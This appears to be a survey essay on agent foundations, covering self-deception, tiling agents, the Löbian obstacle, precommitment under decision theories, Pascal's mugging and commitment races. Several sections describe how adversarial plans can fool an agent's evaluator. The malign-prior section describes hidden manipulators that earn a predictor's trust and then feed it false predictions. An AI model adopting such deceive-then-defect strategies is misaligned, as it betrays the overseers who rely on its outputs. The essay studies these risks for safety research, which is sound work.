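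The researcher later clarified that the complaint was about agents whose main or only aim is to increase their evaluator's output, not about having an evaluator. A person whose sole aim in life was to find the plan they would rate as the most fun would be such an agent. Someone who thinks of five things to do with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator harmlessly. After talking to the reader who had complained about simple evaluators, the researcher attributed most of their apparent disagreement to unclear writing.

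### Fake diamonds

The argument fails against a second objection from the critic of the planning component. He imagined "Liemonds", fakes that the agent's concept of a diamond happens to include. The agent is choosing between research on simulating superintelligences, making diamonds and making Liemonds. Because it is reflective, it rules out the simulations. It then notices that Liemonds take far fewer resources to make than diamonds, and fills the universe with them. Its designers are horrified, but the agent has made no mistake by its own standards.

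Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has a budget of 1,000, and that a diamond costs 10 and a fake costs 1.

| Plan | Evaluator's score | Worth to the agent if it knew all the facts | Worth to its designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make diamonds | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Run a simulation that persuades the agent | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Make fakes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

An agent deceives itself when its evaluator's score for a plan differs from what the plan is worth to the agent. If the plan's worth to the agent differs from its worth to the designers, then the agent has the wrong values from their point of view. The reflective argument gives the agent a reason not to run the simulation, because it would lose by doing so, but no reason to avoid the fakes, and an agent that plans better will make more of them.

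The commenter who had defended the planner replied that fakes and diamonds require different processes. During training, the agent was rewarded for finding diamonds, and it learned habits that lead to diamonds. If it consults books or people about how to get more, it will mostly learn about diamonds. The more diamonds it finds, the better its concept of them becomes. It would have to go out of its way to discover the fakes, and nothing in its history would prompt it to.

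The critic thought this underestimated an intelligent agent. Someone who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer can run their minds later. Nothing like this happened during human evolution, and the copies wouldn't even have genes, yet people easily think of it and some consider it a splendid way to save lives. An agent could arrive at fakes in the same way. Training might remove most of the routes to them, but he compared this to cutting the number of needles in a haystack from 1,000 to 5 when the agent is very good at finding needles. A new environment could also make new kinds of fake possible.

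This exchange is about whether training would give an agent the right concept and habits. If the defender is right, the agent makes diamonds because of its training, and its ability to reflect on its planning contributes little.

The researcher who had asked where the plans come from pressed the same point. An agent might learn the wrong lesson because somebody mistook a picture of a diamond for a real one and rewarded the agent for it. Or it might learn to like clear, pretty stones and cover the universe in quartz. In the school story's terms, a mother might raise a boy who values challenges and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. The follow-up essay's answer is that values needn't be perfect, and that a person who loses one rule about sweets still values sweets. But a missing rule is a smaller problem than a rule that favours the wrong thing, and the preference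 for pink diamonds was reassuring only because pink diamonds are still diamonds.

Another reader defended the researcher by separating the question of how an agent's thinking should work from the question of how to train an agent to think that way. The reader said that the essays address the first question and that wrong values belong to the second. The objector accepted this description of the essays but said that anyone choosing between designs has to answer both questions.

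Some cases fall between self-deception and wrong values. The objector imagined an agent that really values diamonds and finds that it can save energy by allowing a few impurities. It runs so many factories that even a saving of 0.001 per cent is worth having, so it has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Its concept of a diamond may never have been precise enough to settle this. The search for efficiency leads the agent towards these borderline stones, and it may not be able to tell whether it is discovering what it values or talking itself into accepting a product that takes less energy to make.

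The argument also applies less to an agent that wants only a high score or, like AIXI, only reward. The researcher describes a man called Bill who wants only to believe that he has diamonds and studies neuroscience to delude himself more effectively. The objector points out that Bill could be careful about this. Before putting electrodes in his brain, he might check that the person who woke up believing in the diamonds would still be him.

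## Can an agent trust its judgement of its own judgement?

An agent that chooses how to search for plans has to predict what each search method will lead to. These predictions can be useful even though they come from the same evaluator whose mistakes the agent wants to avoid, because the agent can judge a search method without looking at the plans that would fool it. It needs to know roughly how often its evaluator goes wrong and how badly, but not which plans it misjudges.

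People can know that some of their beliefs are wrong without knowing which ones. An author can believe each of the 500 factual claims in her book and still expect readers to find mistakes. If each claim is 99 per cent likely to be true and the errors are independent, the chance that all 500 are true is less than 1 per cent. She can't correct the errors until she knows where they are, but she can hire a fact-checker.

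### Knowing that there are errors

An agent that knows the pattern of its errors can sometimes identify them. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and every score is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. Suppose the average true value is 0, and the agent compares a plan that scores 11.5 with one that scores −8. The first plan is worth either 1.5 or 21.5, and the second is worth either 2 or −18. Values of 21.5 and −18 are practically impossible, so the agent should take the plan that scored −8.

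This works because the agent has the right description of its errors. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such a correction is trustworthy only if the truth is among the possibilities the agent started with. They also doubt that an agent can use its prior to anticipate the flaws in proposals that a search has optimised to score well under that same prior.

An agent could improve its description of its own evaluator by keeping records. If it has carried out 200 plans, and on average they delivered 30 per cent less than it predicted, it has evidence about the evaluator that doesn't depend on the evaluator's assessment of its own accuracy. But those records cover only searches of the size it has already run, and a much larger search can reach kinds of plan it has never tried.

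Self-checking can fail completely when a single mistake affects both the plan and the check. Value-child, for example, believes he gets distracted in class partly because he hasn't had brain surgery, so he asks his friend to operate, and dies. If he had asked himself whether the operation was a good idea, he would have relied on the same mistaken beliefs about surgery.

Value-child makes such mistakes less often because he isn't looking for plans that fool him, but the mistakes are no less serious. He might have done better to ask how often children are right about medicine after reading one book, a question he could answer without understanding surgery. The researcher who defended value-child conceded that the boy would probably be fooled by plans if someone who wanted him to be idle controlled what he saw.

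### Choosing from a short list

When an agent estimates the value of several search methods and picks the best, the optimiser's curse applies to that choice too, but less severely because there are fewer options. With ten equally good methods, the winning estimate is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, compared with about 7.1 for a search over 10¹² equally good plans.

The comparison makes the agent look better than it is if methods are harder for it to judge than plans, because its errors about methods will then be larger. The list of methods also has to be short. If the agent chose a search method by scoring every program 40 bits long, it would compare about 10¹² methods, as many as there were plans. Some might score well only because of a mistake in how the agent judges methods. The agent would be safer choosing among a few methods that it knows from experience or has learned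 from others.

### Deciding how to decide

An agent that chooses how to plan needs a method for making that choice, a method for choosing that method, and so on. If it tried to justify every level before acting, it would never act.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should include the cost of thinking when it maximises expected utility. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a method for programs in 1991. On their account, a computation is valuable only because it may change what the agent does. Let a be the action that the agent would take now, and a_c the action it would take after a computation c. Then

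$$\text{value of } c = E[U(a_c)-U(a)]-\text{cost of the time}$$

Suppose Emmy can take a road worth 10 or a path that is equally likely to be worth 14 or 4. The path is worth 9 on average, so without further thought she takes the road. She could first check a map to learn what the path is worth, but checking would lose her 0.5. Half the time she would switch to the path and gain 4, so checking would gain her 2 on average, or 1.5 after subtracting the 0.5. If the path could only be worth 9.5 or 8.5, she would take the road whatever the map showed, so checking would only lose her 0.5.

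An agent usually can't calculate the value of a computation exactly without doing the computation. Russell and Wefald's programs estimate it from how much similar computations have changed their scores in the past. They also evaluate each computation as if they would act immediately afterwards, so they can miss the value of two computations that are useless separately but useful together.

Making the estimate also takes time. If this lowers Emmy's payoff by 0.1, and deciding whether to make the estimate lowers it by another 0.1, and so on, then after 20 levels she has lost the expected gain of 2 from the map. At some point she has to follow a rule that she doesn't evaluate on the spot. The rule can come from habit, evolution or a designer. She may revise it later, but she will need another rule to do so.

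The economist Barton Lipman formalised the regress in 1991. His agent may be unsure which action is best, which procedure would find the best action, which procedure would pick that procedure, and so on. He showed that, under suitable conditions, one sufficiently rich set of options can represent the whole series, so that choosing how to choose from it adds nothing. An endless regress can therefore be a well-defined decision problem. This result helps a theorist describe the agent, but it doesn't give the agent a starting point.

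The formula for the value of a computation also doesn't specify whose judgement U represents. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that updates its beliefs properly can't expect to lose by looking at free information. Yet an agent can expect to lose by looking at more plans if one of them would fool it. Good's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agent now agrees with how it will judge things later, and an agent that expects to be fooled doesn't.

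The diamond-making agent, for example, could make 100 diamonds or run the simulation that would persuade it to value a worthless plan at 1,000,000. Running the simulation is worth nearly 1,000,000 by the agent's later judgement, but by its present judgement it would lose 100 diamonds. The formula protects the agent only if U is its present estimate of what its later choice will achieve.

However, Emmy would gain nothing from the map if she never trusted her later judgement. An agent has to trust most of its future thinking without knowing what that thinking will conclude. The LessWrong entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of deciding whether to think for another minute.

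The usual case is a successor more intelligent than the agent. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, says that the agent has to reason about such a successor abstractly. If the agent could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as intelligent. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning the drive to a new city without planning every step one will take there. Standard decision theory can't represent such a plan, because it assumes that an agent sees every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent, told only that its future self will be rational, could work out what that self will do.

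### Proving that a successor is safe

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if the component supplies a valid proof that the suggested action has at least as high an expected utility as the fallback. As long as everything its logic can prove is true, the agent never does worse than its fallback.

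Suppose the component suggests that the agent turn itself into a new agent of the same design. Leaving itself unchanged raises the same question, because this agent treats its future self as part of the environment. From outside, the suggestion is easy to defend. The successor will either use its fallback or act on a proof, and whatever it proves is true, so it will do at least as well as its fallback. To give this argument itself, the agent has to prove in its own logic that

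$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi \quad\text{for every } \varphi$$

where □ again means "is provable". But by Löb's theorem, which also causes the five-and-ten problem, a logic that proved the formula could prove every φ, including "0 = 1" and the claim that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback.

This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. A consistent agent of this kind can't use the argument to approve a successor with the same logic, even if the rewrite is obviously harmless. It could instead try to predict each of the successor's decisions, but *A simple model of the loebstacle* points out that this can't rule out a bad decision unless the successor is in some sense less intelligent than the agent.

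Adding the missing trust as an axiom doesn't work either. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent that wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later. Because it trusts its future self's reasoning, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Each future self reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses only standard set theory can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button at once.

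Giving up proofs doesn't necessarily solve this. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which uses probabilities in place of proofs, is subject to nearly the same paradox.

### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied "tiling" agents, which approve of successors that share their important properties, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. The simplest way around the obstacle uses a series of logics. T₀ is standard set theory, and each later logic adds the assumption that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and has to stop.

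Fallenstein and Soares describe a more promising method that uses an infinite series of logics, each of which trusts the next. This allows endless rewrites, but the trust covers only certain kinds of statement, such as the claim that the machine never destroys the world, provided that a computation could check it for any given period.

Notes from a MIRI workshop, also titled *Vingean Reflection*, describe designs that avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. They also list ordinary tasks that most or all of these designs can't do.

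- An agent proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. A week later it reads the note and knows that it must have found a proof, but it can't conclude that the theorem is true.
- An agent sees an exact copy of itself finish working on the decision it now faces. It could save time by doing what the copy did, but it can't trust the copy's proof that the action is safe.
- An agent with a strict safety requirement can't prove that it will remain safe, so it wants to destroy itself. Some designs avoid this only by rewriting themselves every time they examine their own code.

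The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested letting an agent act on "I have proved φ" as if φ were true, without letting it believe φ. This solves the notebook problem, but not the problem of copying or the original obstacle. A critic of the obstacle accepted the mathematics but argued that an agent can trust another by acting on its beliefs, as long as those beliefs are sound. That works if the other agent acts only on what it can prove, but if it also acts on what it merely trusts, the first agent has to trust more than the other's proofs.

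One reader thought that an agent shouldn't imitate its copy. If a predictor told an agent which action it was about to take, the agent could reason that it only takes provably safe actions, conclude that this one must be safe, and take it, whatever it was. The reader wanted every decision to rest on a check that some version of the agent had carried out. The workshop notes therefore limit the problem to copies that made the decision themselves. The agent with the button doesn't meet this condition, because each version leaves the checking to the next.

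### Trust without proof

Demski and colleagues study trust between agents that use probabilities. They say an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't modify that self given the chance. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

They first prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, if the environment responds only to the agent's outward behaviour. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in a single calculation, so it never has to rely on a later decision that it can't predict.

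A more realistic agent chooses its response to each observation separately, so its choices can be badly coordinated. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and wipes its memory of the first press. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too. Demski and colleagues assume that such traps don't occur, and also limit each self-modification to changing the response to one observation.

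They also need an assumption they call "faith in joint argmax". Roughly, the agent must expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option would be if it could work out now which option that was. They consider this a strong assumption, like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing which move it is.

The optimiser's curse is another reason to doubt this assumption. If an agent knows its later self will choose by uncorrected scores, it can't expect the choice to be worth as much as its score. Its trust would be reasonable if its later self corrected the scores first, but that requires an accurate description of its errors.

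*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of notes that extends this theorem, considers the case where the assumption is only approximately true. If the assumption is wrong by at most ε, the agent may prefer to modify itself, but only for an expected gain of at most ε. For a later self that chooses among ten equally good options by uncorrected scores, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, ε would be 1.54. According to the notes, the error will remain an obstacle unless it shrinks to zero across all possible self-modifications as the agent learns.

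Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences. Value-child couldn't have learned how good his operation was either.

Demski and colleagues turn to logical induction for agents that can't see every consequence of what they know. Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced it in 2016. The traditional argument for obeying the laws of probability is that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. But finding those bets may require knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. A logical inductor only has to avoid the losing bets that are easy to find.

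Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that such an inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. For a claim φ and a probability p, the result is roughly

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

If the inductor learns only that it will later consider φ more than 90 per cent likely, it should already consider φ at least about 90 per cent likely. The result avoids the paradoxes of self-reference because it is approximate and blurs the threshold p slightly. The inductor's trust in its future beliefs is similar to the trust in old notes that the agent with the notebook lacked.

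However, the theorem describes only the long run and gives no useful limit on how long that takes. It concerns the beliefs of a single algorithm, not the choices of a redesigned successor. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a problem for an updateless agent because it relies on them. They conjecture that further conditions on its beliefs would allow a better theorem.

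### Passing on a flawed evaluator

A consistent agent can't prove that everything it proves is true, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle. To avoid plans that fool its evaluator, an agent has to believe that the evaluator makes mistakes. The obstacle allows this belief, and the agent can collect statistics about the errors as it would for any other unreliable instrument. The obstacle matters when the agent wants a guarantee about a replacement, such as a planner that compares a billion plans instead of a million. The agent can test the new planner and estimate the risk, but it can't prove that the planner is safe by assuming that everything it proves is true.

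A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, Demski's appeal for help with tiling research, asked how much the obstacle matters if designers fix a system's top level and let only the lower levels improve. This would stop the regress and avoid some of the difficulty, since the agent would never have to approve a new top level, but the agent also couldn't correct a mistake in that level.

An agent can also trust its successors completely and be wrong. If its concept of a diamond includes fakes, it can pass that concept on to every successor, and each will approve of the next. The theorems relate an agent's present judgement to its later judgement, and both may contain the same mistake. They also don't model the later self whose judgement the agent has most reason to distrust, one that has just read a plan written to persuade it.

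## Does avoiding self-deception take a commitment made in advance?

Before reading a plan written to persuade it, an agent could bind itself to ignore the plan, much as Parfit's traveller could sign an agreement to pay the driver. Whether it needs this commitment depends on how the plan would mislead it. There are four possibilities in this reference's own analysis.

1. The agent picks a way of searching that never produces the fooling plan. An ordinary choice is enough.
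2. The agent meets a plan with a suspiciously high score and discounts the score. It needs a good prior, and a commitment adds nothing.
3. Considering the plan changes the agent's evaluator, so the agent can no longer see the mistake. It has to arrange its protection earlier.
4. Another agent supplies the plan because it predicts the response. The protection is a policy, which some decision theories recommend without any commitment.

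### Never meeting the plan

A commitment protects an agent from a later self that would choose differently. The agent that preferred a reliable generator to an exhaustive search made no commitment and did not need one, because it will have the same preference tomorrow if its aims and information stay the same.

CDT, FDT and UDT agree about this choice, because nobody is predicting it and its results are ordinary causal effects. EDT could go wrong if agents with poor evaluators tend to choose cautious search methods. Choosing caution would then be evidence that one's own evaluator is poor, and an EDT agent might search recklessly to avoid that evidence, just as it gives up smoking in the medical example. However, an agent that already knows its evaluator's record learns nothing more about the evaluator from its choice, so it doesn't have this reason to search recklessly.

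An agent might also abandon a good method gradually. *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* describes people whose successive "time slices" are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma with one another. Each slice thinks its own contribution to a shared good is trivial, so none contributes. An agent could keep extending its search in the same way, telling itself each time that one more plan can hardly matter. It avoids this problem if it gives small risks their full weight. If being fooled would lose it 100 units of value and each extra plan has a one in a billion chance of fooling it, the agent should stop when the next plan's expected benefit falls below 0.0000001 units. It needs a commitment only if it will later ignore risks this small.

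### Discounting a suspicious score

Suppose the agent does come across a plan with an extraordinary score. With invented numbers, let the prior probability be 10⁻⁹ that a plan has this score and deserves it, and 10⁻⁶ that it has this score and is a worthless trick. The probability that the score is true is then

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-9}+10^{-6}}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

A score of 100 is therefore worth about 0.1, so the agent chooses an ordinary plan worth 8 instead. But a score of 1,000,000 is worth about 1,000, so the agent carries out a plan it thinks is almost certainly a trick.

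The discount fails because the agent used the same prior for both scores. A plan worth a million ought to be rarer than a plan worth 100. The next table shows what happens if the prior for a true score s is 10⁻⁹ at s = 100 and falls at different rates as s rises, while the probability of a trick stays at 10⁻⁶.

| Prior that the score is true | Value of a score of 100 | Value of a score of 1,000,000 | Value of a score of 10¹² |
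|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Falls as 1/√s | 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Falls as 1/s | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Falls as 1/s² | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.00000000001 |

Discounting works for every score only if the prior falls at least proportionally as the score rises. A normal distribution of true values falls much faster. A limit on value also works. If the agent knows that no plan can be worth more than 8,000, because the supply of carbon to turn into diamond is limited, even the highest possible score is worth slightly less than 8 after the discount.

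The same arithmetic underlies a puzzle that Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In Bostrom's version (*Pascal's mugging*, 2009), an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back more the next day. Pascal puts the chance of getting 100 livres at perhaps one in 1,000. When the mugger raises the promise to 20,000 livres, Pascal answers that this is much less likely. His credence falls as the promise grows, so he keeps his wallet.

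The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger waits for this answer before offering him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is 100 days, minus the one Pascal gives up. Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

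If Pascal makes a mistake, it is agreeing to a single probability for promises of every size. Baumann (2009) remarks in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger never objected to Pascal's earlier reasoning that bigger promises are less credible. Pascal could have kept reasoning that way.

It is less clear what would justify the right rate of decline. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which lowers the prior for a hypothesis in proportion to how many people it would put in the agent's power. This makes the prior fall roughly as 1/s. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might also rule out such hypotheses when they are probable enough to deserve attention. An agent that applied the penalty could need an enormous amount of evidence before it acted on a real opportunity to help a billion people.

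Russell (2022) continues the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would help him plan for future muggers. Planning in advance doesn't help by itself, because the mugger doesn't change Pascal's values or his prior. If Pascal calculates at breakfast that the offer is worth 99 happy days, he will plan to accept it, and might even bind himself to do so. UDT would recommend the same, since it follows the policy that looked best beforehand.

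### A plan that changes the reader

A persuasive plan may change how the agent judges plans. The agent then sees no reason to discount the plan's score, because the plan looks good by its new standards.

Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, a commitment he needed only because he chose to hear the Sirens' song. He put wax in his crew's ears, so they never heard it. The wax resembles a search method that never produces the plan that would fool the agent.

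An example with invented numbers shows what such a commitment is worth. An agent can open a report that has a 90 per cent chance of containing an improvement worth 5 and a 10 per cent chance of being a trick that will persuade the agent to do something that loses it 100. Anyone who reads the report will find it equally convincing either way. An outside checker, who hasn't read the report, charges 1 and catches 95 per cent of tricks without rejecting any improvements.

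| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Leaves the report unopened | 0 |
| Reads it and acts on it | −5.5 |
| Reads it and acts only if the checker approves | 3 |

The best plan is to read the report and then have it checked. But after reading it, the agent is convinced, and the check looks like a waste of 1. To use the report safely and get the 3, the agent must make sure beforehand that it cannot act without approval, perhaps by giving the checker the only key. If it can't arrange this, it should leave the report unopened, which is an ordinary choice and needs no commitment.

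That assumes the agent can decide whether to open the report. If it may come across persuasive plans by accident, it needs a safeguard already in place, based on something it can recognise before it has read much. For example, it could refuse to act alone on any plan from an unknown source. A rule against ever changing its mind would be safer still, but with it the agent could never learn from a good argument.

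An agent needs protection here whichever decision theory it uses. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents need no binding commitments because they can adopt the best disposition "on the fly". This may be right while an agent still has its old beliefs and values, but once the report has changed them, even a flawless FDT calculation starts from the wrong inputs and recommends the trick. An agent that expects a report to damage its judgement also has a good reason to assign that information a negative value. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents never do this therefore has to assume that the agent will use what it learns sensibly.

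UDT offers more protection because it chooses policies using the agent's initial beliefs. If the report only changes the agent's present beliefs, a UDT agent can still follow a policy of ignoring reports of this kind. UDT gives no protection if the report changes the agent's utility function or convinces it to stop using UDT. A CDT or EDT agent that can arrange the check beforehand will do so, because the arrangement changes what it later does.

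### A trick aimed at a predicted response

In another version of the mugging, the mugger threatens to simulate people and torture them unless the victim hands over the wallet. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that a person can deal with this version by committing to ignore all blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides. That commitment doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who offers such a trade. A policy of refusing every extravagant promise would discourage liars, but it would also turn away an honest magician, so the agent must still judge how common honest magicians are.

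A threat differs because it is usually worth making only to someone who will give in. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with mechanical blackmail, a case first described by Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it got out. She writes a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She therefore runs it only if she predicts the agent will pay, and she predicts perfectly.

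If the letter arrives, CDT and EDT agents pay, because they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so she sends them the letter. Both kinds of agent would have paid earlier for a way to bind themselves to refuse. An FDT agent takes into account that a policy of paying would bring the letter and a policy of refusing would prevent it. It therefore refuses, and the blackmailer doesn't send it the letter.

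The policy can be right even when it sometimes ends badly. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses even while it holds the letter and knows that it is one of the mistakes. If the error rate is 0.11 per cent, refusing costs $1,100 and the agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print this second rate as 0.011 per cent, which appears to be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

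This depends on the blackmailer responding to her prediction. If she would run the program whatever she predicted, refusing would not prevent the threat and would cost $1,000,000, so FDT recommends paying. A blackmailer who knows this has a reason to become someone who makes threats whatever she predicts.

A predictor can also exploit EDT without making a threat. In XOR blackmail, the agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A predictor who knows the truth, and has a reputation for honesty, sends a letter asking for $1,000. She explains in the letter that she sends it only if either the house is sound and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent will refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying is proof of a sound house, so an EDT agent pays, even if it understands itself perfectly.

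Paying does not protect the house from termites. If the chance of termites is 1 per cent, an agent that refuses to pay loses $10,000 to termites on average. An agent that pays loses that plus an average of $990 to the predictor. CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay.

A fooling plan can work similarly. In the earlier example, the probability of a trick was fixed at 10⁻⁶. But an adversary who knows that the agent divides suspicious scores by about 1,000 can write a worthless plan that scores 10,000. The agent will value it at 10 and prefer it to its ordinary plan, worth 8. Tricks with that score then become common. If the agent notices and starts to reject them, the adversary stops writing them, the score looks more trustworthy, and the agent becomes vulnerable again. Because the probability of a trick depends on how the agent treats such plans, the agent should choose a policy rather than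 treat the probability as fixed. Under the original prior, always rejecting strangers' plans with such scores gives up very little.

A good record is weak evidence against this kind of trick. Demski and Garrabrant use the name "adversarial Goodhart" for cases in which other agents deliberately make a measure worse, and they point out that these agents have no reason to start until testing is over. They also think a large enough search will include some options that are themselves adversaries, so the trick can come from within the search.

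### Reasoners inside the universal prior

Christiano argued that even an ideal predictor could have adversaries among its hypotheses. His predictor uses AIXI's weights, which halve with every extra bit of program length. This weighting is called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. Mark Xu gives the argument in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

1. A short program can run a whole universe with simple laws, such as the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours.
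2. In some of these universes, beings evolve that have preferences and can plan. Over a very long time they come to control more and more of their surroundings.
3. To count as a hypothesis, the program must also read a string of predictions from somewhere in its universe. Xu mentions sampling one cell at regular intervals, or checking whether the number of live cells is odd.
4. Beings who work this out, and who care about other universes, could take control of the place where the program reads its output.
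5. They could copy the predictor's observations correctly for as long as it took to earn its trust, then give a false prediction at a moment when it would affect a decision they cared about.

Whether this works depends on the programs' weights. Suppose an honest program for the predictor's observations is 1,000 bits long and the one containing the manipulators is 980 bits long. The manipulators' program then has about a million times as much weight, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Both programs have matched every observation so far, so the predictor believes the manipulators. If their program were 20 bits longer instead of 20 bits shorter, the odds would be reversed.

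Nobody has measured these lengths, and much of the dispute is about them. The manipulators' program has to describe a universe and where to read the output in it, while the honest program has to describe our universe and find the predictor's data in it. Sceptics doubt that beings elsewhere could guess which of the countless possible outputs is worth controlling. Trying to control all of them would take a lot of resources, and if they picked only one, it would probably not be ours. Christiano replies that they could at least pick at random, and that beings trying to gain influence should do better than that.

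Cole Wyeth, who studied AIXI's embeddedness failures with Hutter, came to take the argument more seriously. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), he observes that the universal prior does not favour hypotheses in which some agent is computing it. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so the prior leaves out something its user knows. Wyeth thinks manipulators may be able to exploit this mistake, though he still has many reservations about the argument.

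*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* makes a related argument that doesn't need the universal prior. In its example, humans ask an oracle whether to go to war with aliens. The oracle suspects that it may be in a simulation run by a civilisation whose values are closer to the aliens' than to the humans'. If such simulators arrange bad outcomes for oracles that recommend war, an oracle that can't tell whether it is in a simulation may advise against war. The oracle in the real world then gives advice that suits the simulators.

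In both arguments, the manipulators act because they expect the predictor to respond. They would have no reason to try if the predictor's policy was to behave as if nobody were simulating it. The universal prior cannot include such a policy, because its formula fixes the weight of every program. Real systems can only approximate the prior, and an approximation that uses little compute may never run a program large enough to contain reasoners. In the title of a 2022 essay listed in the forum index *Malign Prior Arguments*, Charlie Steiner says that the prior is malign and that "It's not a big deal".

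### Two different temptations

A fooling plan differs in an important way from the second box, although both can look like attractive options that a wise agent would have bound itself to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine meeting a CDT agent as it walks away from a perfect predictor with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if it had taken one box, the agent answers that it would have left with nothing, and that it is glad it took both. It knows every relevant fact, has no regrets and, by its own theory, has made no mistake.

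An agent that wants diamonds and has carried out a plan that fooled it would regret the plan on learning the facts, because it misjudged what the plan would do and so chose badly by its own values. Better information would have prevented the mistake, so an agent that can foresee the danger has a reason to avoid it under any of the four theories. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, more information never leads a CDT agent to leave the second box behind once the predictor has made its prediction.

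A reflective agent can therefore choose a safe search method without solving Newcomb's problem. The theories differ when the danger comes from persuasion or prediction, as the table shows.

| Theory | If the plan would change its evaluator | If someone predicts its response |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Needs protection beforehand, and will arrange it if it can | Must bind itself early enough to affect the prediction |
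| EDT | Needs protection beforehand, and will arrange it if it can | Would bind itself to refuse blackmail, but otherwise pays, even in the termite case |
| FDT | Needs protection beforehand, since its procedure would start from altered beliefs or values | Refuses without binding itself, if it knows what depends on its procedure |
| UDT | Protected against changes to its beliefs, but not to its values or its method | Refuses without binding itself, if its earlier self could foresee the case |

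That UDT needs no explicit commitment therefore matters less than it seems to, because a UDT agent always acts as though it had made one at the start.

### Racing to commit

If a policy of refusing threats is valuable, an agent has a reason to adopt one early, and so does every other agent. Kokotajlo (2019) describes the danger of this in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, and so don't care whether someone created their present options by behaving badly. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves.

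Two such agents might play Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver's best option is then to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo says that an agent is at a disadvantage if it learns about the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment comes first in time. The agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other agent. He says that becoming updateless is like making a whole set of commitments at once.

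The agents can end up in conflict even if each only wants to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two agents that resolve to punish bullies but disagree about which demands count as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have $10 to divide, and the second agent has no use for more than $5.

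| Standard of fairness | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | $6.67 | $3.33 |

If the first agent has committed to accepting no less than $6.67 and the second to accepting no less than $5, their minimum demands total $11.67, but they have only $10 to divide. Each regards the other as the bully. If both have also committed to punishing bullies heavily, they will punish each other heavily over a shortfall of $1.67.

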